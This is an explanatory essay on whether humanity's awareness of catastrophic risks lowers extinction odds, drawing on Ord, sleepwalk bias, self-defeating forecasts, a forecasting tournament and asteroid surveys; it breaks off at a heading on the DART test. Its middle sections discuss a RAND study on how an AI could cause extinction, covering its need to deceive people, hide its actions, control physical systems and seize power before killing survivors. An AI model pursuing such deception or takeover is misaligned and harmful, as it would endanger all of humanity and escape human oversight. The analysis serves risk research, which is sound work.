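# Does awareness of a catastrophic risk make humanity much less likely to be destroyed by it?

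## The argument that people avoid the disasters they can see coming

Philosophers, scientists and forecasters disagree about how likely human extinction is in the coming century. Much of the disagreement is about how much people would do to stop a disaster they knew was coming. One common view is that they would do a great deal, so a danger people understand is much less likely to kill everyone than one nobody has noticed.

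A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mentioned one common threshold, a single disaster that kills at least 10% of the people alive. The Black Death may have reached it. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and perhaps one person in ten worldwide, yet civilisation in Europe did not collapse.

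Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the book discussed in that interview, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. An estimate for existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as an estimate for extinction, and people who cite one to dispute the other are often talking about different outcomes. Some forecasting studies add to the confusion by counting a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

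The argument that extinction is unlikely runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt quickly, so killing all of them is hard.
2. People usually learn of a serious danger before it arrives.
3. People want to live, and they have the means to act on what they learn.
4. So extinction is unlikely in the near and medium term.

An essay in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argues on biological grounds that humans are hard to wipe out. Humans have the largest range of any mammal and eat thousands of species of plants and animals. With 7.8 billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 78 million. People also adapt quickly through culture. They developed boats and fish-finders in a few thousand years, whereas whales took millions to evolve flippers and sonar. The essay also suggests that warning helps people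 survive. Given ten years' notice of an asteroid, they could probably store enough food to last through years of cold and darkness. It adds that humanity has so far escaped traps of its own making through nuclear treaties, pollution controls and vaccines.

The conclusion that the risk is low could be true even if awareness does nothing to reduce it. Scientists only confirmed in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, so for almost all of the 200,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed, people survived this threat without knowing about it. Their survival is decent evidence that asteroids are a small risk per century, but it is no evidence that foresight works. Awareness could also cut a risk sharply and still leave it alarmingly high. Showing that awareness lowers a risk therefore requires comparing the world as it is with one in which nobody knew about the risk, not just estimating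 how high the risk is.

Estimates of a risk can fall because people reduced the danger or because they learned it was smaller than they had believed, and the two are easily confused. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen since his book for two unrelated reasons. People had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, so the world was no longer on the worst of the standard emissions paths. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less probable. Only the cut in emissions averted any danger, because the planet's sensitivity itself had not changed. Someone who saw only the total drop in risk might credit all of it to human foresight.

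The distinction matters less for natural dangers, because humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries already shows that the risk is small. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, finds that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely and that the likelihood of extinction from human-made threats is far more uncertain. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving threats such as engineered viruses. If these threats are unlikely to cause extinction, it must be because they could not kill everyone or because people will stop them, and awareness is relevant to the second possibility.

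### Where awareness could help

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops a catastrophe that has started from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive, and able to recover, if it does. A danger has to get past all three to kill everyone, so its probability of causing extinction is a product:

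p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. To illustrate how much awareness might help with some invented numbers, suppose that knowing about a danger halves both c and g but leaves e unchanged.

| | Nobody is aware | People are aware |
|---|---|---|
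| A catastrophe starts (c) | 10% | 5% |
| It becomes global (g) | 20% | 10% |
| It kills everyone (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction (p) | 0.1% | 0.025% |

Halving any one factor halves p, so two halvings cut the risk to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given effort could halve each factor. Comparing percentage points would be misleading, because taking five points off c in the left-hand column halves the risk of extinction, while taking five points off g reduces it by only a quarter. Some factors can hardly be changed. When a large asteroid hits, the damage is global more or less at once, so g is close to 100% and knowledge has to help earlier, by making it possible to deflect the asteroid, or later, through stored food.

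The example leaves e unchanged because much of humanity's resilience doesn't depend on awareness of the risk. People live scattered over the planet, some spend months cut off from everybody else, and some have several years' food in store. How far that would protect them is a question about the first premise, not about the claim that foresight helps.

Knowledge does not guarantee prevention either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort human-made dangers into six types, by how many people it takes to cause them and what those people know. Only two types depend on ignorance. A few people may try something new without realising it is dangerous, or a great many people may do something whose harm stays hidden for years, as happened with asbestos. In the other four, the people involved already know about the danger. Accidents happen despite precautions, terrorists want the damage, armies inflict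 it to win, and people who share a resource keep wrecking it because each of them gains from doing so.

The multiplication is exact if each factor is conditional on the one before it. But people tend to judge each layer separately, with ordinary times in mind, and then multiply, which can greatly understate the risk if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose the world is calm 90% of the time, and the three layers then have a 5%, 15% and 3% chance of failing. In the other 10% it is in turmoil, perhaps because of a great war, and the chances rise to 55%, 65% and 23%. The averages over all periods are 10%, 20% and 5%, as in the table. Multiplying them gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, but the actual chance is about 0.84%, nearly all of it from the periods of turmoil.

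Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, though they give reasons to expect them. A regional war could wreck the international cooperation that many defences need, and two global catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone where either alone would not. Their small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to the airport, and the congestion had forced staff to give up the usual safeguard of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

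A subtler problem is that the right-hand column of the table assumes the catastrophes prevented by awareness are a fair sample of all catastrophes. Awareness may well prevent only those that people would have contained anyway. If so, c falls from 10% to 5%, but g rises from 20% to 40% because only the harder cases remain, and the risk of extinction stays the same.

### Sleepwalk bias

Awareness might cut a risk to a quarter of its size, or not reduce it at all. Separately, Stefan Schubert (2016) suspects that the people who estimate these risks give human effort too little credit. He argues this in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short blog post that writers on the subject still cite. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and others predicted environmental ruin, exhausted resources, or chaos when computers reached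 the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard and cleverly to prevent it, and that the forecasters left this work out. He calls this error "sleepwalk bias" because the forecasters assumed that people would sleepwalk into disaster.

Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will react to it and change it. The other is that people confuse predictions, which are what someone would bet on, all things considered, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless people act. Speakers switch between the two, often without noticing, and a warning will sound too gloomy if listeners take it for a prediction.

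Schubert draws a modest conclusion from this. If people who study existential risk share the bias, that is one reason to be somewhat less worried, though other reasons could outweigh it. They may not share it, since they have thought about these matters a lot, and they may even have overcorrected. It would also be dangerous to relax because of this argument, since the stakes are enormous and few people work on the problem.

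The evidence is weak, because Schubert offers only a handful of remembered cases, and each supports the argument only if the danger was real. If the year-2000 computer problem was never going to cause a catastrophe, then the people who predicted one were wrong about computers, and their mistake is not evidence about the effect of human effort. One reader of the post suggested checking the outcomes of a representative sample of predictions and warnings, but conceded that this would be hard. Another listed four disasters that nobody stopped, namely the slide into the First World War, which took more than a month, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that people obviously do sleepwalk into disasters. The claim is that people expect this more often than it happens, so the counterexamples are cases in which observers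 confidently expected someone to act and nobody did. Some of the four probably qualify, since the reader described an expectation that diplomats would surely work something out.

After this exchange Schubert added a list of the conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. Schubert's examples are the 2008 crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
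- People can observe the danger, but it does not stand out enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Climate change is the example.
- Conflicts get in the way, as in 1914, or everyone hopes that somebody else will bear the cost, as with climate change again.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, uncertainty and lack of salience mostly make it harder to notice a danger in time, while conflict and technical difficulty make it harder to do anything about it. Awareness here means that people able to act know a danger exists and roughly how it would arise. It directly addresses only one item on the list, the danger that people cannot see, though it also helps with speed if it comes early enough. Voters can know about a danger and still care more about the price of petrol, and governments on the edge of war can understand what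 a war would do and still go to war.

Schubert also guesses that people do not distinguish enough between dangers that humanity is likely to sleepwalk into and dangers that it is not. They would then be too pessimistic about the manageable dangers and too optimistic about the harder ones. If that is right, nobody can correct for sleepwalk bias by lowering every estimate by a fixed percentage, and Schubert recommends modelling the likely response to each existential risk separately. The distinction matters for extinction because, of all the dangers people worry about, those that could kill everyone are the most likely to get past prevention and response, that is, to meet several of the five conditions at once.

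### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, made a far stronger claim in his "law of slow-moving disasters", which holds that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". A reader quoted the law and Adams's four examples under Schubert's post, and other readers challenged the examples.

Adams's first example was Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, after which farmers learned to grow more. One reader objected that Malthus had said food would run out if population grew without limit, and that this could be avoided. On that reading, Adams counted a warning as a failed prediction. The next example was the nuclear war that everyone expected in Adams's childhood and that never came. A reader doubted that people had seen this disaster coming and found a way around it, given the decades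 of standoff, several near-launches, and a Soviet collapse that surprised nearly everyone. The remaining examples were oil, which was supposed to have run out by now, and American government debt, which was supposed to have ruined the economy. The deficit was shrinking, but somebody pointed out that the debt was still growing.

Schubert distinguished sleepwalk bias, which is a tendency in forecasts, from Adams's law, which is about how things turn out all things considered. A single clear counterexample refutes Adams's law, but sleepwalk bias can be real even if humanity fails to avoid many disasters.

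Critics of Adams's law cite smoking and the transatlantic slave trade as counterexamples. By their test, people failed to avoid a disaster if they could see the harm growing over a long period. By 2000 the death rate from smoking had begun to fall in rich countries, which showed that it could be reduced, but it was still rising in poorer countries. The slave traders knew from the start what they were doing to their captives, and the trade grew anyway. Defenders of the law reply that hardly anyone at the time regarded the slave trade as a disaster, and that once some people did, they acted quickly. Quakers in Britain took up the cause in 1783, campaigners founded an abolition society in 1787, and the British trade ended twenty years later. The critics answer that the law doesn't specify who has to recognise the disaster, or when.

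The critics have the stronger case, at least against the law as Adams worded it, but their examples don't rule out a narrower version. Neither smoking nor the slave trade threatened everybody, and in the slave trade the people who could have stopped the harm were profiting from it while others suffered. Extinction would kill the decision-makers too. Perhaps people reliably avoid slow disasters that threaten those in charge. That is more plausible, but it depends entirely on self-interest, which may be weak when the harm lies beyond a politician's lifetime. Fewer cases support it than Adams's list suggests. Anyone defending a law like this can also explain away any disaster that did happen by saying that nobody had properly seen it coming.

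A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that slow problems seldom move people to act, even when they get attention, because human brains evolved to notice other kinds of threat. This is nearly the opposite of Adams's view that slowness helps by giving people time. The Wilson Center thinks slowness is the trouble, since there is never a particular day when people must act. Both could be right about different dangers, which is roughly what one would expect from Schubert's list.

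### Forecasts that change the thing they forecast

A forecast of disaster can act as a warning and so change the chance of the disaster. Flood forecasts get people to build dikes, and epidemic forecasts keep people at home, whereas forecasts of the sun's death have no effect on the sun. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's post, points out that when forecasts affect the outcome, each one changes the probability the forecaster is trying to estimate.

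Suppose a forecaster announces that a disaster has probability p, and that the true probability then becomes 0.4 − 0.5p, because more alarming announcements produce more effort. If the forecaster says 0%, nobody bothers and the true risk is 40%. If the forecaster says 40%, people take fright, and the true risk drops to 20%. Suppose the forecaster corrects the figure to 20%. People relax a little and the risk goes back up to 30%. The only accurate announcement is the one that comes out equal to its own result:

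p = 0.4 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.4, and p ≈ 0.27

Only about 27% comes true. A forecaster who kept revising would get there eventually, by way of 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5%.

A commenter on the essay noted that an accurate figure of this kind always exists if the true risk changes smoothly with the announced one, but may not exist if the true risk jumps suddenly. For example, a government might do nothing about forecasts below 25%, leaving the risk at 40%, but mount a huge effort in response to forecasts of 25% or above, cutting the risk to 5%. Any forecast below 25% would then be too low and any forecast of 25% or above would be too high, so no single number would be accurate.

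A less accurate forecast can also do more to prevent a disaster. In the smooth example, a forecaster who cared only about prevention would announce a risk of 80%, which would reduce the true risk to zero and make the forecast very wrong. Schubert makes the same point. Telling people that there will be a disaster if nobody acts doesn't move them much, because they know that somebody will act. Telling them simply that disaster is likely works better, which may be why people say it. But this works only while the audience believes the forecaster, and each averted disaster that looks in hindsight like a false alarm makes the forecaster less credible.

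The essay's remedy is to make forecasts conditional, giving one probability if nobody responds and another if governments take some specified action. The first serves as a warning, and the second can be accurate. Conditional forecasts would also reveal hidden disagreements. Two people who give very different odds of an AI catastrophe may agree about the technology and disagree only about how strictly governments will regulate it.

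This makes the usual appeal to history harder to use. A long list of failed predictions of doom could mean that the dangers were never real, or that the predictions prompted people to avert them, and only a close look at each case can show which. Schubert also remarks that if gloomy forecasts can defeat themselves, so can cheerful ones. People who believed Adams's law would have less reason to take the precautions that the law depends on.

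### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimate in the field already accounts for people's efforts to reduce the risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He says this assumes substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and that assuming business as usual would have given substantially higher figures. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), his best guess is about one in three if humanity carries on mostly ignoring these risks. He thinks people will probably do enough to halve that risk, and could basically eliminate it if they made a really serious effort.

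On these figures, humanity's response halves the risk. Someone can therefore accept that people act against dangers they see coming, and that this makes a very large difference, and still end up with a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would tolerate in an aircraft. Ord's estimate covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so it does not necessarily contradict the view that extinction alone is unlikely. Because the estimate already accounts for the human response, lowering it to correct for sleepwalk bias would count that response twice.

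Ord describes the numbers as best guesses and says his estimates for individual risks could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an admiring online commentary on the book, describes that margin as surprisingly narrow and says that being unsure by a factor of ten or more may still be appropriate. The one in three figure is less certain than the one in six figure because it assumes business as usual, which Ord told Wiblin and colleagues is hard to define. It might mean that efforts stay at today's level, or that they keep growing as they have been. The gap between the two figures is Ord's estimate of how much a response would reduce the risk, so that estimate depends on a judgement about how people will behave.

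Ord bases that judgement on the nature of the risks, most of which, in his estimate, come from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. As those technologies mature, he expects signs of their power that nobody could ignore and near misses that alarm people. He also thinks the case for caution can persuade almost anyone if its advocates put it well. This argument relies heavily on warning shots. Elsewhere Ord insists that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error", since they allow no second chance, but learning from a near miss is a form of trial and error that depends on luck. By 2024 he had also become less sure how long an alarmed world stays united. In his later talk he recalled having written that a clear and present danger would push national and factional squabbles into the background, but after Covid-19 he thought that this lasts a few months.

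## How hard it would be to kill everyone

If alarm lasts only a few months, more of the weight falls on the argument's first premise, that killing every human being is hard.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000. To get down to 5,000, which some forecasting studies count as extinction, a disaster would have to kill this share of the population:

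1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

The step between the last two rows adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the death toll, but it requires killing 163 of every 164 people still alive. How hard that is depends on why they are still alive. If they live on remote islands, whatever is killing people has to reach them, and each remaining group is harder to reach than the last. If the whole planet is becoming too hot to live on, remoteness hardly protects them.

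The survivors' location also matters. If a disease spared 5,000 people at random worldwide, a city of ten million would have about six of them, and most would never find one another. Five thousand people on one island, with their boats and fields, would have much better prospects.

### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research institute RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society did not count as extinction. They worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate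 change, and what would stand in its way in each case.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everybody, the fires would make less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

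The blasts alone would not kill everyone, because billions of people live outside cities, but they could destroy a much larger share of the world's urban area than one estimate suggests. Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* multiplies 14,000 warheads by 155 square kilometres of destruction each and gets 2.17 million square kilometres, about a fifth of the 10.2 million it gives for the world's urban area. But that urban figure is 2% of the planet's whole surface of 510 million square kilometres, including the oceans. Two per cent of the land is only about 3 million square kilometres, and the blasts could cover nearly three-quarters of that.

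Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Disease rarely drives a species extinct by itself, and *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that it contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Vermeer and colleagues nonetheless thought that a designed combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to kill them another way. Vermeer and colleagues could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

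Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The paper calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage quoted by The Sociable, but says it is unclear what an AI would add.

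So the hypothesis survived one case, remained undecided in another and may have failed in the third. Those results support the premise less than Vermeer's summary that killing everyone would be very hard but not out of the question. In the third case, humanity's numbers and spread would be almost no help, and people would rely on somebody being aware of the gases in time. The pathogen case depends on awareness too, because most communities would isolate themselves only after hearing of the danger.

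Vermeer and colleagues say that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would need extinction as its objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running without people to maintain it, because there would still be survivors to kill after society had collapsed.

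They think an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The last requirement is a serious obstacle while AI depends on power stations and data centres that people run. But it would be a mistake to guess four small probabilities and multiply them, because, as with the layers of defence, they aren't independent. An AI that was good at persuading people would also find it easier to get control of physical systems, and companies may automate their infrastructure simply to save money. Vermeer accepts in Scientific American that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

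The need for an explicit objective is the most doubtful item on the list. *Extinction of the human species* describes an AI that alters the environment on a large scale for its own purposes and kills everyone because it is indifferent to them. RAND argues that nobody could release enough gas by accident, because the release would have to be hidden from observers. But an AI that wanted less oxygen in the air, so that its machinery would not corrode, would have just as much reason to hide what it was doing. It would need only a goal that people would try to stop it from pursuing, which is a weaker condition than wanting them dead.

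### Survivors under a hostile power

Critics of the study who work on existential risk make the more basic objection that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that took power in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. People who survive a conquest remain under the conqueror's control, unlike the 820,000 people who survive a pandemic, for whom the danger has passed.

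Vermeer and colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and an AI that took control first and killed people later would have succeeded. They even considered what an AI would have to do about survivors. But they didn't examine a scenario in which people had already lost control. In their three scenarios, people are free to flee, isolate themselves and look out for suspicious activity, and many of the obstacles RAND found depend on that freedom.

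A reader who defended the study replied that RAND had deliberately studied only techniques for killing everyone, and that losing control of the world would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. That is true of the explosions themselves, but a ruler can also order people out of their refuges or make some of them kill the others, as governments have done in past genocides.

The Dutch example has its own weaknesses. The figure of 0.01% leaves out the fighting before the bombing, and Germany already had an army in the country. The Dutch also expected most of their people to live if they surrendered. People who thought surrender meant death would presumably fight on, although a hostile AI would have no reason to tell them that it did. In one respect the example understates the danger, because foreign armies later freed the Netherlands, and there would be none left to help if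 an AI controlled the whole world.

The critics also complain that the RAND study covers only three methods and that its researchers were trying to guess the plans of something far cleverer than themselves. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it does not show that extinction is likely, because anyone could make the same complaint however many methods the study covered. The critics' better point is that people could lose control before everyone is killed. If they are right, the risk depends mostly on how likely people are to lose control, and estimating how many would survive an attack does not help to estimate that.

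### Whether survivors could rebuild

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A more cautious guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This guess mainly reflects worries that later shocks might finish off small groups, and that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection until each was too small to last. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, also warns that the risk of extinction might be high even if enough people survive to repopulate the planet, because they would be so vulnerable to the next catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a world unable to deflect an asteroid after a nuclear war, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination.

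Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to an estimate cited in *Extinction of the human species*. Indigenous peoples survived, despite being conquered at the same time. But 90% is far below 99.99%, and most of the survivors knew how to feed themselves without trucks, refrigeration or imported fertiliser.

Most people alive today depend on power and food supplies, and cities would soon become uninhabitable if these failed. Humanity's long record of survival comes almost entirely from people who didn't depend on such systems, and the average person now is probably worse at surviving a collapse than the average person 10,000 years ago. That would make a disaster much deadlier, but humanity would go extinct only if the most self-sufficient people died too, and there are still plenty of them. Forecasters who thought extinction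 unlikely have pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of the world. On that estimate, the tribes alone have twice as many people as the 5,000 threshold. However, they live in small, separate groups, and a disaster that destroyed their forests could kill them even if they never met an outsider.

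Islands are another possible refuge. Boyd and Wilson studied which islands might cope with a disaster that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear winter or a huge volcanic eruption. According to The Jerusalem Post, they expect pockets of people to survive, at least for a time, in places such as New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. They considered the disaster's knock-on effects as well as farming. For example, an island that can grow enough food may still be in trouble if its tractors run on imported fuel.

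People could also survive but rebuild a worse society. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that nuclear war poses little direct risk of extinction, but worried that it could wreck international cooperation, destroy some of the good features of liberal democracy, and lead to the release of other weapons, including biological ones. Counting survivors doesn't measure any of this damage, some of which might be permanent.

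### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Over four stages they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

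The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and used the 5,000 threshold for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes. The last column below is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast. This ratio is only a rough guide to what people thought, because the two medians may come from different people.

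| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Both groups evidently believed that most catastrophes would leave survivors, as the first premise implies, but they disagreed about what share would. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of extinction was six times as high. The chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction varied even more with its cause. The superforecasters put it at about one in fifty for a nuclear catastrophe and about one in six for an AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the difference may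 be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

The participants' written arguments were much like those in the dispute over RAND. Those with low estimates stressed the logistical difficulty of killing billions of people, and doubted that an AI would bother with remote villages, much as people don't bother to exterminate raccoons. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else. Both sides also made arguments about awareness. Some participants expected governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, and the great military powers to fight back if it turned on people. Others thought people might dismiss the threat because it sounded so strange.

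Hardly anyone changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this is puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. For a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The two sides' estimates started even further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.

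There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the medians. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that five of 157 forecasters put the risk of extinction at exactly zero. That estimate is hard to defend for any physically possible event. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the wording and asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less swayed by how a question is asked, but nobody tested this.

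By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%. Later predictions over a shorter period were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

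A forecaster could be wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be right about whether AI could kill everyone, but the two questions are connected. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. So faster progress should have raised both groups' estimates, even if they did not change their minds about how hard people are to kill. The check could not settle which group was right about extinction, because they were about equally accurate over all 38 questions and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks.

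On climate technology the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had predicted. Schubert's sleepwalk bias would instead lead forecasters to underestimate what people would do about a known danger. Two technologies are a small sample, and the forecasters may simply have misjudged the engineering, but the remedies for a known danger still arrived more slowly than they expected.

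## Asteroids and other natural dangers

Asteroids best support the claim that people avoid disasters they can see coming. Nobody profits from an impact or has to give up petrol or weapons to prevent one, and astronomers can often predict an asteroid's path decades ahead. A large asteroid on a known orbit meets hardly any of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking.

### How astronomers found most of the large ones

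Astronomers made rough estimates of the danger before anyone tried to deal with it. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) quotes an astronomer who guessed in 1941 that the Earth goes at least 100,000 years between collisions. In 1980 Alvarez and colleagues argued that an object about 10 km wide had killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crash into Jupiter.

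NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide within ten years. In 2005 the US Congress ordered it to find 90% of those at least 140 m wide by 2020. NASA also funds much of the searching, including ATLAS, a set of small telescopes that photographs the whole sky every night. A paper on telescope design, *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), gives recent figures for how much astronomers have found:

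| Width | Share found | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | more than 95% | global |
| 140 m to 1 km | about 40% | a region or a continent |
| 45 m to 140 m | about 10% | local |

These percentages are less certain than they look, because nobody knows how many asteroids there are in total. Telescopes mostly measure brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are 830 near-Earth objects over 1 km wide, give or take 60, and about 20,000 over 140 m. If astronomers have found 95% of the large ones, about 40 are still undiscovered. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) puts the share found at only 88%, which would leave about 100 undiscovered.

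The 2020 deadline passed with roughly half of the 140 m asteroids still undiscovered. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope built for the search, will launch in September 2027 at the earliest. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find about 72% by itself, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), which is short of the target. So even in the easiest case, where the danger is known and the law requires a search, people have looked thoroughly for the asteroids that threaten everyone but have been slow to find those that threaten a region.

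### Learning that a risk is low, and lowering it

In an essay on why extinction matters, Beckstead, Singer and Wage list tracking large asteroids among the steps humanity has already taken to reduce extinction risk, though tracking an asteroid doesn't change its course.

*The Precipice* puts the chance that an asteroid over 1 km wide will hit the Earth this century at 1 in 120,000, and *Extinction of the human species* repeats this figure. Astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids. If those will all miss, and the other 5% are as likely to hit as any asteroid was before the search, the estimate before the search would have been twenty times higher, at 1 in 6,000 per century, or one impact every 600,000 years. The second assumption is reasonable because the undiscovered asteroids are probably much like the others. Nugent and colleagues point out that estimates of how often 140 m asteroids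 hit have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, while the number of known asteroids has grown enormously.

All of that twentyfold fall comes from learning that none of the large asteroids is on course for the Earth. People were already safe from them, so nobody has had to deflect one.

The search was still worth doing, because it might have turned up something worse. Let h be the chance of an impact before anyone looks, f the share of asteroids that people find in time, and d the chance that they can deflect one that is on course. For someone deciding whether to start a programme of searching and deflecting, the risk is:

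risk = h × (1 − f × d)

If people had no chance of deflecting an asteroid, finding more of them would not change the risk of an impact, although people could at least store food or evacuate the impact zone. If the risk starts at 1 in 6,000, people have found 95% of the asteroids, and they have an 80% chance (an invented figure) of deflecting a found one that is on course to hit Earth, awareness lowers the risk to 1 in 25,000. That reduction depends as much on the chance of deflection as on the share of asteroids found.

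### The DART test

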